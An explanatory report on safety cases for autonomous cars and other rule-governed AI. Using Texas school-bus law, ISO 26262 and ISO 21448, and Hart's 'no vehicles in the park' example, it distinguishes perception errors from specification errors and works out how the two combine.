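# Perception errors and specification errors in safety cases for rule-governed AI

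## Safety rules that depend on learned classifiers

Many automated systems work under written safety rules. A driverless car has to stop for a school bus with active signals, and a moderation system on a social network has to take down hateful posts. Following such a rule requires deciding whether a term like "school bus" or "hateful" applies to the case at hand. In many systems that decision is made by a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Engineers train it on examples because they cannot write out the sorting procedure by hand. When the system does something harmful, the classifier may have misclassified the case (a perception error), or the rule may have prescribed the wrong action for a correctly classified case (a specification error). The distinction matters for safety cases, in which developers argue that a system is safe enough to use, because the two errors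 call for different evidence beforehand and different repairs afterwards.

### From sensor data to a stopped car

The legal rule on stopping for school buses has more conditions than the slogan. Under the Texas *Transportation Code*, a driver approaching from either direction must stop before reaching a school bus that has stopped to pick up or drop off a student, if the bus is operating its visual signal. The driver may go on only when the bus moves off, the bus driver waves the car through, or the signal ends. Drivers don't have to stop for a bus on a different roadway of a divided highway. Two roadways count as separate if grass, a barrier or a built divider lies between them, but not if they are divided only by a left-turn lane.

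A concept is a term that someone must judge true or false before applying the rule. This rule has at least four: whether the vehicle is a school bus, whether it has stopped for a student, whether its signal is on, and whether it stands on a separate roadway. Once every concept has a value, the rule prescribes an action, called the verdict, which here is to stop, to keep waiting or to proceed.

*School Bus Detection and Response* (2024), a US patent application, describes how a car might get from its sensors to that verdict. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) supply raw data. Perception software draws a box around each object in the scene and gives it a label such as "school bus". A trained model also classifies the bus as active, inactive or unknown, mainly from its lights. If something blocks the view of the lights, the software can infer the state from an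 extended stop arm, children climbing aboard, or cars stopped close behind the bus. Planning software uses these values to choose a behaviour, and control software operates the brakes and steering. The chain runs from sensor data to concept values, then to a verdict, then to an action.

Someone must translate the law into the software's categories, and the two may not match exactly. The patent application counts both flashing yellow and flashing red lights as active, but the signal lamps that Texas requires flash red, according to the text reproduced in Public.Law's *Tex. Transp. Code Section 547.701*. "Active" in the software is therefore similar to "operating a visual signal" in the statute, but not the same concept.

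### Why engineers train these concepts instead of defining them

The Texas equipment rule is very precise for a law. A school bus must have four alternately flashing red lights, two in front and two behind, with each pair at the same level and visible at 500 feet in normal sunlight. A bus builder can work from that description, but a programmer cannot use it to write software to detect the lights. A camera records a grid of brightness and colour values, and the statute does not specify what those values look like when the sun is low behind the bus, when rain smears the lens, or when the shutter catches the lamps in the dark half of their cycle.

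Even everyday words are hard to define precisely. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, asked what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be, and cited evidence that rules capture human categories of this kind only in part and that people also need examples. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quoted a dictionary definition of "pedestrian", "a person going on foot", and suggested replacing "pedestrian" with "person" to match what the engineers meant. The dictionary definition excludes somebody in a wheelchair, whom a car must also avoid.

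Engineers train the classifier on a large number of recorded scenes, which people have labeled by whether they show a school bus and whether its lights are flashing. A training procedure runs a program on these scenes and adjusts the program's many numerical parameters until its outputs mostly match the labels. The finished classifier can then label new scenes, usually correctly, but no line of its code defines a school bus.

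Unlike a specification, which covers every possible input, a training set covers only the inputs it contains. Salay and Czarnecki argued that dangerous cases tend to be rare in training sets, and that the world may change over time so that a set no longer matches it. They also examined the methods for verifying and testing software that are recommended by ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems. About half of these methods, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends each, cannot be applied to a component that has no specification. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) still gives the lack of specifications for learned modules as the reason safety analysis of such systems is hard.

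Engineers write partial requirements for classifiers. For example, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) turns "identify pedestrians" into a requirement that the box around each pedestrian be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would hold the whole person. This requirement is testable, but it is much narrower than what people want from the car. The guidance calls the difference between the intention and the written requirement a "semantic gap".

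The rule itself may also be unfinished. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes safety requirements as scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unwritten expectations. The school-bus statute is more precise than most rules are at first.

### Thresholds, errors and reference labels

A classifier usually produces a score, and the developers choose the threshold above which the system treats the concept as true. Suppose a bus half hidden by a van gets a score of 0.62 for "signals active". The car stops if the threshold is 0.5 but drives on if it is 0.7. Ideally the score can also be read as a probability, so that about 80% of objects detected with a score of 0.8 are what the classifier reports.

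A false positive occurs when the classifier reports a concept that is absent, such as when it mistakes a parked yellow truck for a loading bus and the car halts. A false negative occurs when the classifier misses a concept that is present, such as when it takes a loading bus for an ordinary vehicle. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and raising it does the opposite. Only a better classifier or better sensors can reduce both.

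Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, gives a reason to favour fewer false negatives. Later software can often filter out a false alarm, for instance by checking whether the object behaves plausibly over time, but it has little to check if the classifier never reported the object. Needless stops can also be dangerous, since the driver behind may not expect them. The training data does not determine how many needless stops are acceptable to avoid failing to detect one bus, so someone has to decide.

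Testers count a classifier's errors by comparing its outputs with reference labels. A reference label is the value of a concept that testers treat as correct, together with the procedure that produced it; engineers often call it "ground truth". The definition includes the procedure because different procedures can label the same object differently. Argoverse's *3D Object Detection*, a public benchmark for driving software, has a separate SCHOOL_BUS category for buses that mainly carry school children and can control traffic with a stop sign and flashing lights. *Mixed Signals* (2025), another driving dataset, puts school buses under "Bus" along with city and intercity buses. A classifier that outputs "bus" for a school bus is therefore correct by the labels of *Mixed Signals* but wrong by Argoverse's.

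Neither label is enough to apply the Texas rule. Argoverse's category covers vehicles that *can* stop traffic with their lights, but the rule also depends on whether the lights are flashing now. A classifier could score perfectly on the category without detecting this.

### What a safety case is

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical explosion of 1974 and the loss of the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Connected Automated Driving's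 *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the new framework as built around a safety-case approach.

In a safety case, a claim is a statement about the system that could turn out false. Evidence is whatever bears on the claim, such as test results, analyses and operating records. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim. Hawkins uses the example of an insulin pump, where the top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. This is divided into three smaller claims, one for each way the pump could hurt a patient (blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, infection), and the engineer keeps dividing until each claim rests directly on evidence. The finished case usually makes the top claim more or less probable rather than proving it.

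A sketch for the school-bus rule needs four lines:

1. System claim: on the streets where it operates, the car passes a loading school bus no more often than a stated, tolerable rate.
2. Classifier claim: the car recognises a school bus with active signals early enough to stop, with a stated rate of misses. The evidence is a test against reference labels.
3. Rule claim: stopping for such a bus, and waiting until the signals end, is the right thing to do in the situations the car will meet. The evidence is a review of the rule against the law, its purpose and a wide range of cases.
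4. Action claim: when the verdict is to stop, the car stops and stays stopped. The evidence comes from track tests and driving logs.

In the safety argument, the system claim follows from the classifier, rule and action claims together. A larger or cleaner test set strengthens the classifier claim but not the rule claim, because its reference labels record what was on the road, not what the car should have done.

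In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) show how to set numerical requirements for a classifier, using the example of a function that keeps a car centred in its motorway lane. The system's probability of failure must be below one in a hundred million per hour. From this they derive two limits for the component that detects lane markings: a recall above 0.910 (the share of real markings that it finds) and a precision above 0.995 (the share of reported markings that are real). The detector can miss almost one marking in eleven and still meet the system requirement only because a single miss does little harm. A long run of errors is dangerous, so the requirement on the car's estimated position allows a large error for at most 143 camera frames in a row. The team also had to use judgement in setting the limits. One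 step of the calculation called for an accuracy of 0.973, but they settled on 0.889 after considering other safeguards and validation results.

A good safety case also includes a search for reasons it might be wrong. Hawkins distinguishes evidence that a claim is false from reasons to doubt that the evidence given supports it. For the classifier claim, a recorded drive in which the car failed to detect a bus would be the first kind. Finding that every bus in the test set was yellow and filmed at noon would be the second, because the claim might still be true but the test would no longer give much reason to believe it. Neglecting such challenges has had grave results. After a British Nimrod aircraft was lost in Afghanistan in 2006, the official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that its safety case had missed the key dangers and amounted to a paperwork exercise.

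### Two repairs that do different work

Suppose a developer gives the car only the rule "stop for a school bus with active signals". On a divided highway, the car will brake for a bus on the far side of a concrete barrier, where Texas law requires no stop and the traffic behind does not expect one. The classifier identified the bus correctly, so retraining it on more buses will not change the car's behaviour. The rule needs the exception for separate roadways, but the software must then also judge whether the roadways are separate. If a classifier mistook a left-turn lane for a divider, the car would fail to stop for the bus and put children at risk.

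Suppose a rule about stopping for school buses copies the statute word for word, but the classifier cannot detect a bus's flashing lamps against a low sun. Rewriting what the car must do after it detects the lamps will not help, because the rule is never triggered. The developer could tie the rule to something easier to detect, such as any large yellow vehicle that has stopped, but that would be a different rule and would give wrong results in some other cases.

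Regulators have had reason to examine both perception and specification in Waymo's driverless cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records a software change to the priority between waiting for a school bus and keeping out of other vehicles' way. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a car that drove on after a remote assistant wrongly answered "No" to a question about active signals. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports a new federal query in November 2026 covering 2,895 vehicles.

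One of two broad ways to support a safety claim about the whole car is a compositional argument, which derives it from separate claims about the parts. These are often written as contracts, under which a component guarantees some property as long as stated assumptions hold. The derivation is the hard part. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) cites a published template that gives a crash rate per million miles as a sample system claim and a detection rate for traffic lights as a sample component claim, but no argument from one to the other.

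An end-to-end test compares the whole car's behaviour with the desired outcome, without examining its internal workings. It can expose dangerous conditions that nobody had thought of, but as Burton points out, the variety of real roads limits how much a passed test can show about the remaining risk.

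## The two errors defined, and how they combine

Five symbols are enough to define perception errors and specification errors exactly. Let x be a case, such as one encounter between a car and a stopped school bus. c(x) is the correct values of the rule's concepts in that case, and ĉ(x) is the values the system gives them. R is the rule, which turns concept values into a verdict. H(x) is the intended verdict, or what the car should do given the rule's purpose. Some named authority or procedure has to settle H(x); for the school bus, it could be the Texas statute as a court would read it.

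The system's verdict is R(ĉ(x)), which follows from the values it has. With perfect perception the verdict would be R(c(x)). The definitions compare these with each other and with H(x):

- Perception error: ĉ(x) ≠ c(x)
- Verdict-changing perception error: R(ĉ(x)) ≠ R(c(x))
- Specification error: R(c(x)) ≠ H(x)
- Wrong verdict: R(ĉ(x)) ≠ H(x)

The earlier example of a bus loading beyond a concrete barrier involves a specification error, whatever the classifier reports, because the rule has no exception for divided highways and gives "stop" on the correct values when the intended verdict is "proceed". A verdict-changing perception error occurs when the classifier misses a bus's lamps against a low sun. The correct values give the intended verdict, "stop", but the system's values give "proceed".

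The definitions assume that c(x) exists, which is doubtful in borderline cases, where a concept's definition does not settle whether it applies. They also require H(x) to be determined independently of the rule. A developer who treats the written rule as the definition of correct behaviour will never find a specification error, because R(c(x)) and H(x) are then equal by construction.

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) list a US recall of a driving system that the manufacturer had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. The system worked as designed, but judged against traffic law, it had a specification error at every sign it rolled through. Koopman and Widen expect that even if a study showed that rolling stops prevent rear-end collisions, people would still find the risk unreasonable because the car would be breaking the law automatically.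 Two analysts could count different specification errors in the same recordings if one set H(x) by traffic law and the other by total injuries.

ĉ(x) contains the values that reach the rule after any filtering or tracking. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi following a long articulated bus. Its sensors detected both halves, but its tracking software ignored the rear half in favour of the front, and the car drove into the back of the bus. This counts as a perception error even though the detection was correct. If a classifier misses a bus in one camera frame but the tracking software fills the gap, the rule receives the correct value, so there is no perception error.

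### Misreadings that do no harm

A system can misread a concept and still reach the same verdict as it would have with the correct values. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a stop-type road sign that a neural network has never seen. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also requires stopping, the car stops as it should.

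The share of misreadings that are harmless depends on the logic of the rule. The Texas rule requires a stop only if all four of its conditions hold, so misreading one condition changes the verdict only when the other three hold. Under the full Texas rule, a car can misread the lamps of every bus beyond a barrier without ever reaching a wrong verdict because of it. A classifier's error rate can therefore be much higher than its rate of verdict-changing errors, and two classifiers with the same benchmark score can differ greatly in how often their errors change the verdict.

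Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, similarly distinguish an error in a network's output from a failure of the whole driving system. Some safeguards reduce the network's weaknesses, and others stop its errors from becoming failures. Burton likewise counts a wrong output as a safety failure only if later processing does not compensate for it well enough. These safeguards work before the rule or around it. A misreading can also be harmless because of the rule's own logic, but it can then become harmful if someone edits the rule.

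Harmless misreadings are still worth recording, because the network that misclassified an unfamiliar stop-type sign as another stop-type sign might classify the next unfamiliar sign as a speed limit.

### When two errors cancel

Suppose the only possible verdicts are "stop" and "proceed". Let p be the share of cases with a verdict-changing perception error, s the share with a specification error, and b the share with both. In a case with both errors, the system's verdict and the intended verdict each differ from R(c(x)). Since only one other verdict exists, they must be the same, so the errors cancel and the car acts as intended.

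The verdict is therefore wrong exactly when one error occurs without the other. Perception errors occur alone in p − b of cases and specification errors occur alone in s − b, so:

P(wrong) = (p − b) + (s − b) = p + s − 2b

The bus beyond the barrier shows how this can happen. The rule with no exception calls for a stop that the law does not require. If the barrier hides the lamps and the classifier reports them as off, the car drives on, which the law allows.

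The table gives invented figures for two routes, each with 1,000 school bus encounters. To keep the example simple, every perception error is a failure to see flashing lamps, and every specification error involves a loading bus beyond a barrier.

| Cases per 1,000 | Town route | Highway route |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict-changing perception errors (p) | 60 | 60 |
| Specification errors (s) | 50 | 70 |
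| Both errors, cancelling (b) | 20 | 40 |
| Perception error alone: car passes a loading bus it should stop for | 40 | 20 |
| Specification error alone: car stops needlessly | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong verdicts | 70 | 50 |
| Wrong verdicts with perfect perception | 50 | 70 |

On the town route, 70 verdicts are wrong (60 + 50 − 40). A perfect classifier would eliminate the 40 cases in which the car passes a loading bus, but 50 verdicts would still be wrong, including 20 where a misreading had cancelled out a specification error. On the highway route, 50 verdicts are wrong (60 + 70 − 80), and perfect perception would raise the number to 70.

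In general, perfect perception changes the rate of wrong verdicts from p + s − 2b to s. The rate rises when more than half of the verdict-changing perception errors fall on cases where the rule is wrong (2b > p). That share is one third on the town route and two thirds on the highway route.

Such a high share is unlikely to arise by chance. If the two errors were statistically independent, b would equal p × s, or about 3 cases per 1,000 on the town route and 4 on the highway. Perfect perception could then make things worse only if the rule were wrong in more than half of all cases. Otherwise, the reversal occurs only if something makes misreadings more common where the rule fails. On a divided highway, an obvious candidate is the barrier, which makes the rule wrong and also blocks the camera's view of the lamps.

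Counting wrong verdicts also treats them all as equally bad. On the highway route, perfect perception would prevent 20 passes of a loading school bus but cause 40 more needless stops. Most people would probably accept that trade, although it adds 20 wrong verdicts to the total. Developers therefore need a separate count for each kind of wrong verdict to decide whether a change has made the car safer.

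Cancelling errors are easy to overlook because the car behaves correctly and nobody files a report. They appear when someone improves one part of the system without the other, so it is risky for a safety case to take credit for them. A developer who claims 50 wrong verdicts per 1,000 on the highway route would have to withdraw the claim after installing a better classifier, but a claim of at most p + s, or 130, would remain true.

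### More than two verdicts

The identity holds only if there are just two possible verdicts. Suppose the car can stop, slow down or proceed at normal speed, and is meant to slow down for a school bus flashing yellow. A rule that treats yellow lights as "active" contains a specification error, because it would make the car stop. If the classifier also misses the lights, the car proceeds at normal speed. Both errors have occurred, but the verdict is still wrong.

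Let k be the share of cases in which both errors occur and the verdict is still right. The errors fail to cancel in a share b − k of cases, so the rate of wrong verdicts is (p − b) + (s − b) + (b − k), or p + s − b − k. If there are only two possible verdicts, k always equals b, but with three or more it can be anything from zero to b, so p, s and b alone don't determine the rate. If only 5 of the 20 double errors on the town route cancelled, 85 verdicts would be wrong instead of 70.

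The bound P(wrong) ≤ p + s holds with any number of verdicts. If neither error occurs, the system's verdict equals R(c(x)), which equals H(x), so the verdict is right. Every wrong verdict therefore involves at least one of the two errors, and the number of wrong verdicts cannot exceed the sum of the two error counts.

The rate of wrong verdicts also cannot be less than the difference between p and s, because a perception error can be cancelled only by a specification error and vice versa. If all that is known about the town route is that p is 60 and s is 50, there could be anywhere from 10 to 110 wrong verdicts per 1,000. Narrowing that range requires evidence about which errors occur together, and separate tests of the classifier and the rule do not provide it.

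### Why a new rule needs a new measurement of p

The value of p depends on the rule R as well as the classifier, because R appears on both sides of p's definition. When developers rewrite the rule, p can change even if the classifier stays the same.

Suppose the developers of the highway route's rule add the missing exception for separate roadways, and the new rule gives the intended verdict in all 1,000 cases when its concepts are correct. Then s is zero. The value of p also falls, from 60 to 20, because 40 of the 60 missed sets of lamps belong to buses beyond a barrier, where the new rule lets the car proceed whether or not the lamps are flashing, so those misreadings are now harmless. Someone who kept the old value of p would predict 60 wrong verdicts, more than the 50 before the repair.

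It falls that far only if the car can recognise a separate roadway perfectly, which the old rule did not require. If the car recognises every real barrier but mistakes a left-turn lane for a barrier in 15 encounters where it used to stop correctly, p is 35. The number of wrong verdicts has fallen from 50 to 35, but in all 35 the car passes a loading bus, compared with 20 before.

Rewriting a rule can also make it more sensitive to the same misreadings. A cautious developer might begin with "stop for any stopped school bus". This rule does not mention the lamps, so misreading them cannot matter, but the car will wait behind empty parked buses. Adding "if its signals are active" removes those specification errors, but the car will then drive past a loading bus whenever the classifier misses its flashing lamps.

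The school-bus patent application allows the value "unknown" for a bus's signals. Real lamps are either signalling or not, so "unknown" never appears in c(x), and R(c(x)) never uses the rule's instruction for it. If that instruction is "proceed" and the lamps are flashing, the result counts as a perception error, even though a person wrote the bad instruction into the rule. Changing the instruction to "stop" would prevent the error without retraining, but would cause some needless stops.

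Koopman and Widen describe a crash with a similar structure. Another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which braked but hit the person. After stopping, the robotaxi lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over, dragging the person underneath. Presumably no rule required the car to move with somebody under it, so by the definitions this was a perception error. But Koopman and Widen fault the car for moving before it had established where the injured person was, and a rule could have required that check. The definitions identify where the verdict went wrong, which may not be the best place to make the repair.

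### Execution errors, stale data and malfunctions

A car can also reach the right verdict and still do the wrong thing. In an execution error, the concepts and the rule are both right, but the action does not follow the verdict. The car decides to stop for the bus, for example, but its control software brakes too gently and it rolls past. A moderation system might correctly decide to remove a hateful post and then delete the reply below it. Neither a better classifier nor a better rule would help. If e is the rate at which the system reaches the right verdict but does not carry it out, the earlier bound extends to actions:

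P(wrong action) ≤ p + s + e

Errors from stale input data are harder to classify. Suppose workers removed a highway barrier last month but the car's map still shows it. The software reads the map correctly and reports that the roadways are separate, so the car passes a loading bus. The reported value is wrong for the current road. The formulas compare values regardless of how they arose, so this case adds to p. More training would not fix it, though, because the car needs a newer map.

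Delays inside the car can have the same effect over a shorter time. Sämann and colleagues list excessive computation time as a neural-network error, alongside false positives and false negatives. An output that arrives half a second late may be correct for the scene the camera recorded but wrong for the current scene. Investigators can check for stale data by giving the software current data and seeing whether the concept value becomes correct.

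A malfunction occurs when hardware or software doesn't work as it should, such as when a camera connector is loose or a program divides by zero. Malfunctions can corrupt a concept value, the calculation of a verdict or the braking command, even when the trained model and the written rule are both sound. Burton separates faults in the computer that runs a model from weaknesses in the model itself, and leaves the faults to established functional safety methods.

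A malfunction that changes a concept value and thereby the verdict counts toward p, as stale data does. Anyone using p to decide what to repair should therefore split it by cause. If 10 of the 60 perception errors on a route came from an old map and 5 from a loose connector, retraining could prevent at most 45.

### What ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 cover

Car manufacturers already divide the causes of hazards using two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning behaviour, which Koopman and Widen quote as "failure or unintended behavior of an item with respect to its design intent". They point out that this approach relies on the implicit assumption that a system is safe if it carries out its design perfectly. In this report's terms, that means assuming there are no specification errors.

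ISO acknowledges this assumption in the introduction to ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). The standard, often called SOTIF, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has malfunctioned. ISO calls the causes of these hazards "functional insufficiencies" and defines two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. A performance insufficiency is a limit on technical capability that contributes to such behaviour. In both cases, a "triggering condition" in the surroundings has to activate the weakness.

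One of ISO's examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The circumstances that make the sign look like a vehicle are the triggering condition, and the system's inaccurate perception is the performance insufficiency. In another example, a cruise control's specification gives an inadequate following distance, so the car drives too close to the one in front, which is an insufficiency of specification. Under the definitions based on c(x) and H(x), the first example is a verdict-changing perception error and the second is a specification error, which matches ISO's classification.

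In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) show that an analysis that considers only malfunctions can miss hazards. They studied a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads, such as divided highways with clear lane markings. The perception software may wrongly judge a road to be suitable even when no hardware or software has failed. Under ISO 26262, unintended activation of the feature fell into the lowest class, which carries no special safety requirements, because the driver remains responsible for the car. Under ISO 21448, the same feature had a hazard that could cause severe injuries and needed further assessment.

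Keeping the standards separate is partly a choice. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be regarded as systematic faults, the term in ISO 26262 for faults built into a design, but justifies a separate standard because they need different countermeasures. That seems right for classifiers, since replacing a working camera with an identical one will not help a classifier see lamps against the sun. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the separation creates extra work to keep the activities and documents under the two standards consistent. A revision of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* had reached the working-draft stage by July 2026, and its stated scope keeps the two kinds of insufficiency.

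### Where ISO 21448 draws the line differently

The largest difference concerns requirements on the classifier. Suppose the rule for school buses is correct, and engineers derive from it a requirement to detect active signals from 50 metres away. The classifier meets this requirement, but on a fast road the car needs 80 metres to stop. At that distance the system classifies the active signals as inactive, so it gives the wrong verdict. Under the formulas, this is a verdict-changing perception error, because correct concept values would have made the car stop.

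Under ISO 21448 it is an insufficiency of specification. A note to the definition extends the term to requirements that engineers derive from the main specification. The standard separates what people wrote down from what the technology can do, at every level from the whole car to a single component, whereas the formulas separate the driving rule's input values from its verdict.

It is easy to write an incomplete requirement for a classifier. Burton's example is "detect a pedestrian in the road", which leaves out what counts as a pedestrian, how far away or hidden the person may be, and how many consecutive misclassifications the car can tolerate. A classifier can satisfy one reading of that requirement and still cause a crash. Engineers can use ISO's category to find the faulty requirement and repair the classifier, but not to judge whether the driving rule itself is sound.

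| What happened | By the formulas | Under the ISO standards |
|---|---|---|
| The car mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes | Verdict-changing perception error | Performance insufficiency |
| The specified following distance is too short | Specification error | Insufficiency of specification |
| The classifier detects signals from 50 metres, as required, but the car needs 80 to stop | Verdict-changing perception error | Insufficiency of specification |
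| The car decides to stop, but its brakes are too weak for the slope | Execution error | Performance insufficiency |
| A loose connector cuts off the camera and the car misses the bus | Verdict-changing perception error, caused by a malfunction | Fault (ISO 26262) |

The weak brakes count as a performance insufficiency because ISO's examples include limited actuation, along with limited sensor range and limited computing power. "Performance insufficiency" is therefore not a synonym for "perception error".

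Under the formulas, one of ISO's examples could be either a perception error or a specification error. In the example, a car cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the sign is missing from its specification. If the driving rule is "stop at any sign that requires it" and the classifier has no category for this sign, the concept gets the wrong value, which is a perception error. If the driving rule has no instruction for what the sign means, it is a specification error. ISO classifies both cases as insufficiency of specification.

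The ISO standard also uses "intended" differently. It defines the intended functionality as the specified functionality, and the intended behaviour as what the developer considers nominal. By that definition, the car that rolled through stop signs was showing its intended behaviour. H(x), by contrast, is the benchmark for judging the developer's specification.

Insufficiencies also differ from errors in that they are lasting weaknesses in a system or its specification. One insufficiency can cause thousands of errors or none, depending on how often the triggering condition occurs. Errors happen in particular cases, so testers can count them and calculate p and s. The closest term in ISO 21448 to "perception error" is "output insufficiency", a faulty output from one element of the system. The standard's list of definitions also includes "multiple-point functional insufficiency", for weaknesses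 that cause a hazard only in combination, but it has no term for two weaknesses that cancel each other out.

ISO counts a weakness as an insufficiency only if it can contribute to hazardous behaviour or leave the system unable to deal with foreseeable misuse. A car that waits behind an empty parked bus in a quiet street has a specification error, but perhaps no insufficiency. This restriction suits a safety standard, but *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that it makes the definitions circular. The standard explains hazardous behaviour as the result of functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and defines both of those by their contribution to hazardous behaviour. The formulas avoid this circularity as long as someone determines H(x) without reference to the errors.

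Engineers also get the least help with settling H(x). According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), ISO 21448 gives general guidelines for finding performance insufficiencies but does not refer to any method for finding insufficiencies of specification, which can arise because developers do not know what behaviour a situation requires. A manufacturer could follow those guidelines, collect a great deal of evidence about p, and still know very little about s.

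## Concepts without a settled boundary, and content moderation

The definitions of both errors rely on c(x), the correct values of the rule's concepts. Someone who walks up to a stopped vehicle can usually tell whether it is a school bus. But content moderation policies depend on terms such as "hateful" and "threat", and people who know everything about a post can still disagree about whether such a term applies. If these concepts have no correct value for some posts, a wrong decision about one of those posts may be neither a perception error nor a specification error.

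### No vehicles in the park

The standard example is a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). The rule plainly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. He argued that a general term has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases around it. The rule's wording does not settle the debatable cases, so whoever applies the rule has to decide them.

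The philosopher Friedrich Waismann had already described a deeper source of such cases in *Verifiability* (1945). A word like "pink" is vague because people use it without a fixed limit. Waismann argued that doubt can also arise over a word that seems precise, such as "cat". He asked what we would say about an animal that looked and behaved like a cat and then grew to a gigantic size. Our definition of "cat" doesn't settle whether this animal is one, because nobody had such a creature in mind. Waismann called this possibility of unforeseen doubt "open texture". A longer definition can close only the gaps that its writers foresee.

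Testers will often notice vagueness because the people who label the test cases hesitate or disagree, but open texture may not show up in testing at all. For example, a park rule from 1958 could work for decades before the first delivery robot arrives.

A rule can also give the wrong verdict in cases that aren't borderline. In his 1958 reply to Hart, Lon Fuller described a working truck from the Second World War that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle. If the park authority would welcome the memorial, the rule gives the wrong verdict on a correct value, which is an ordinary specification error. Fuller drew a more radical conclusion, that nobody can interpret even a clear-looking term without asking what the rule is for. If he was right, c(x) depends partly on the purpose that is supposed to settle H(x), the intended verdict.

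### The objection, premise by premise

The argument against the two definitions has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A perception error is a difference between ĉ(x) and c(x), so it can occur only where c(x) exists.
2. Only the concept's definition and the facts of the case can fix c(x).
3. In some cases, the definition and the facts together leave the value open.
4. In those cases c(x) does not exist, and neither does R(c(x)), which the definition of a specification error needs.
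5. Therefore, when a system fails in such a case, no fact settles whether the classifier or the definition was at fault.

Suppose a camera at the park gate classifies a mobility scooter as a vehicle and keeps the gate shut, although the park authority wants to let people on mobility scooters in. If a mobility scooter is a vehicle, the camera classified it correctly and the rule needs an exception, so this is a specification error. If it isn't a vehicle, the rule was fine and the camera made a verdict-changing perception error. People can agree on all the facts, and on what should have happened, and still disagree about which error occurred.

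The first premise is true by definition. Some philosophers reject the third. Timothy Williamson argued in *Vagueness* (1994) that vague words have sharp boundaries, but that we cannot know where they lie. If he is right, c(x) is well defined, but testers still cannot label cases by a boundary they cannot find.

The fourth premise is too strong, because R(c(x)) can have a definite value even when c(x) does not. For example, it may be debatable whether an old school bus that now serves as a mobile library still counts as a school bus. But if it is parked beyond a concrete barrier, the Texas rule lets a car on the other roadway proceed either way. The conclusion therefore holds only when the verdict depends on how c(x) is settled.

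The objection also does not affect the overall failure rate, because the formula for a wrong verdict, R(ĉ(x)) ≠ H(x), does not contain c(x). The park authority can count the people it wrongly turned away without deciding what a vehicle is, but it then cannot tell which of those failures came from the camera and which from the rule. Content moderation can be harder still, because people who disagree about whether a post is hateful often also disagree about whether it should stay up, and then H(x) is unsettled too.

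### Three replies

Suppose the camera makes 30 wrong decisions in 1,000 arrivals. It turns away 12 pushchairs that it mistakes for vehicles, 8 ambulances that it identifies correctly but that the rule should have let in, and 10 mobility scooters. No errors cancel each other out. The table shows how these invented figures would be reported under three replies to the objection.

| Treatment of the scooters | Perception errors | Specification errors | Unattributed |
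|---|---|---|---|
| A panel decides that they are vehicles | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| A panel decides that they are not | 22 | 8 | 0 |
| The operator counts them separately | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| The operator reports a range over both readings | 12 to 22 | 8 to 18 | 0 |

One reply is to choose a reference procedure, such as a panel of experts, and define c(x) as whatever the panel decides. This rejects the second premise, since the panel's decision now also helps to determine the value. Every error then has a definite type, but only relative to that panel. A different panel could move ten errors from one type to the other even if the camera and the rule stayed the same. A panel might also call a scooter "not a vehicle" because its members want the rider to be let in. Specification errors would then disappear from the record, so the panel should judge the concept before it learns what the rule would do.

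An operator who counts borderline cases separately accepts the objection but limits its effect. The operator no longer has to guess, but must still decide which cases are borderline, and that boundary can itself be unclear. Developers could also use the extra category to hide embarrassing failures. A safety case that includes this category should report how many cases are in it and how many of them ended badly, because the person on the scooter is locked out however the failure is classified.

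The operator can also calculate the errors under every admissible reading, meaning any that a competent person could adopt without contradicting the definition, and report the range. Each reading has to apply to all cases alike. The maximums for perception and specification errors should not be added together, because they come from different readings. The reading that gives the most perception errors, 22, gives only 8 specification errors, so adding the maximums would suggest 40 wrong decisions when there were 30. This reply is weak because it depends on listing the readings. Ten independent yes-or-no questions about a policy produce 1,024 readings, and Waismann's argument implies that any list will leave some out.

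### A panel reads Bluesky's policy

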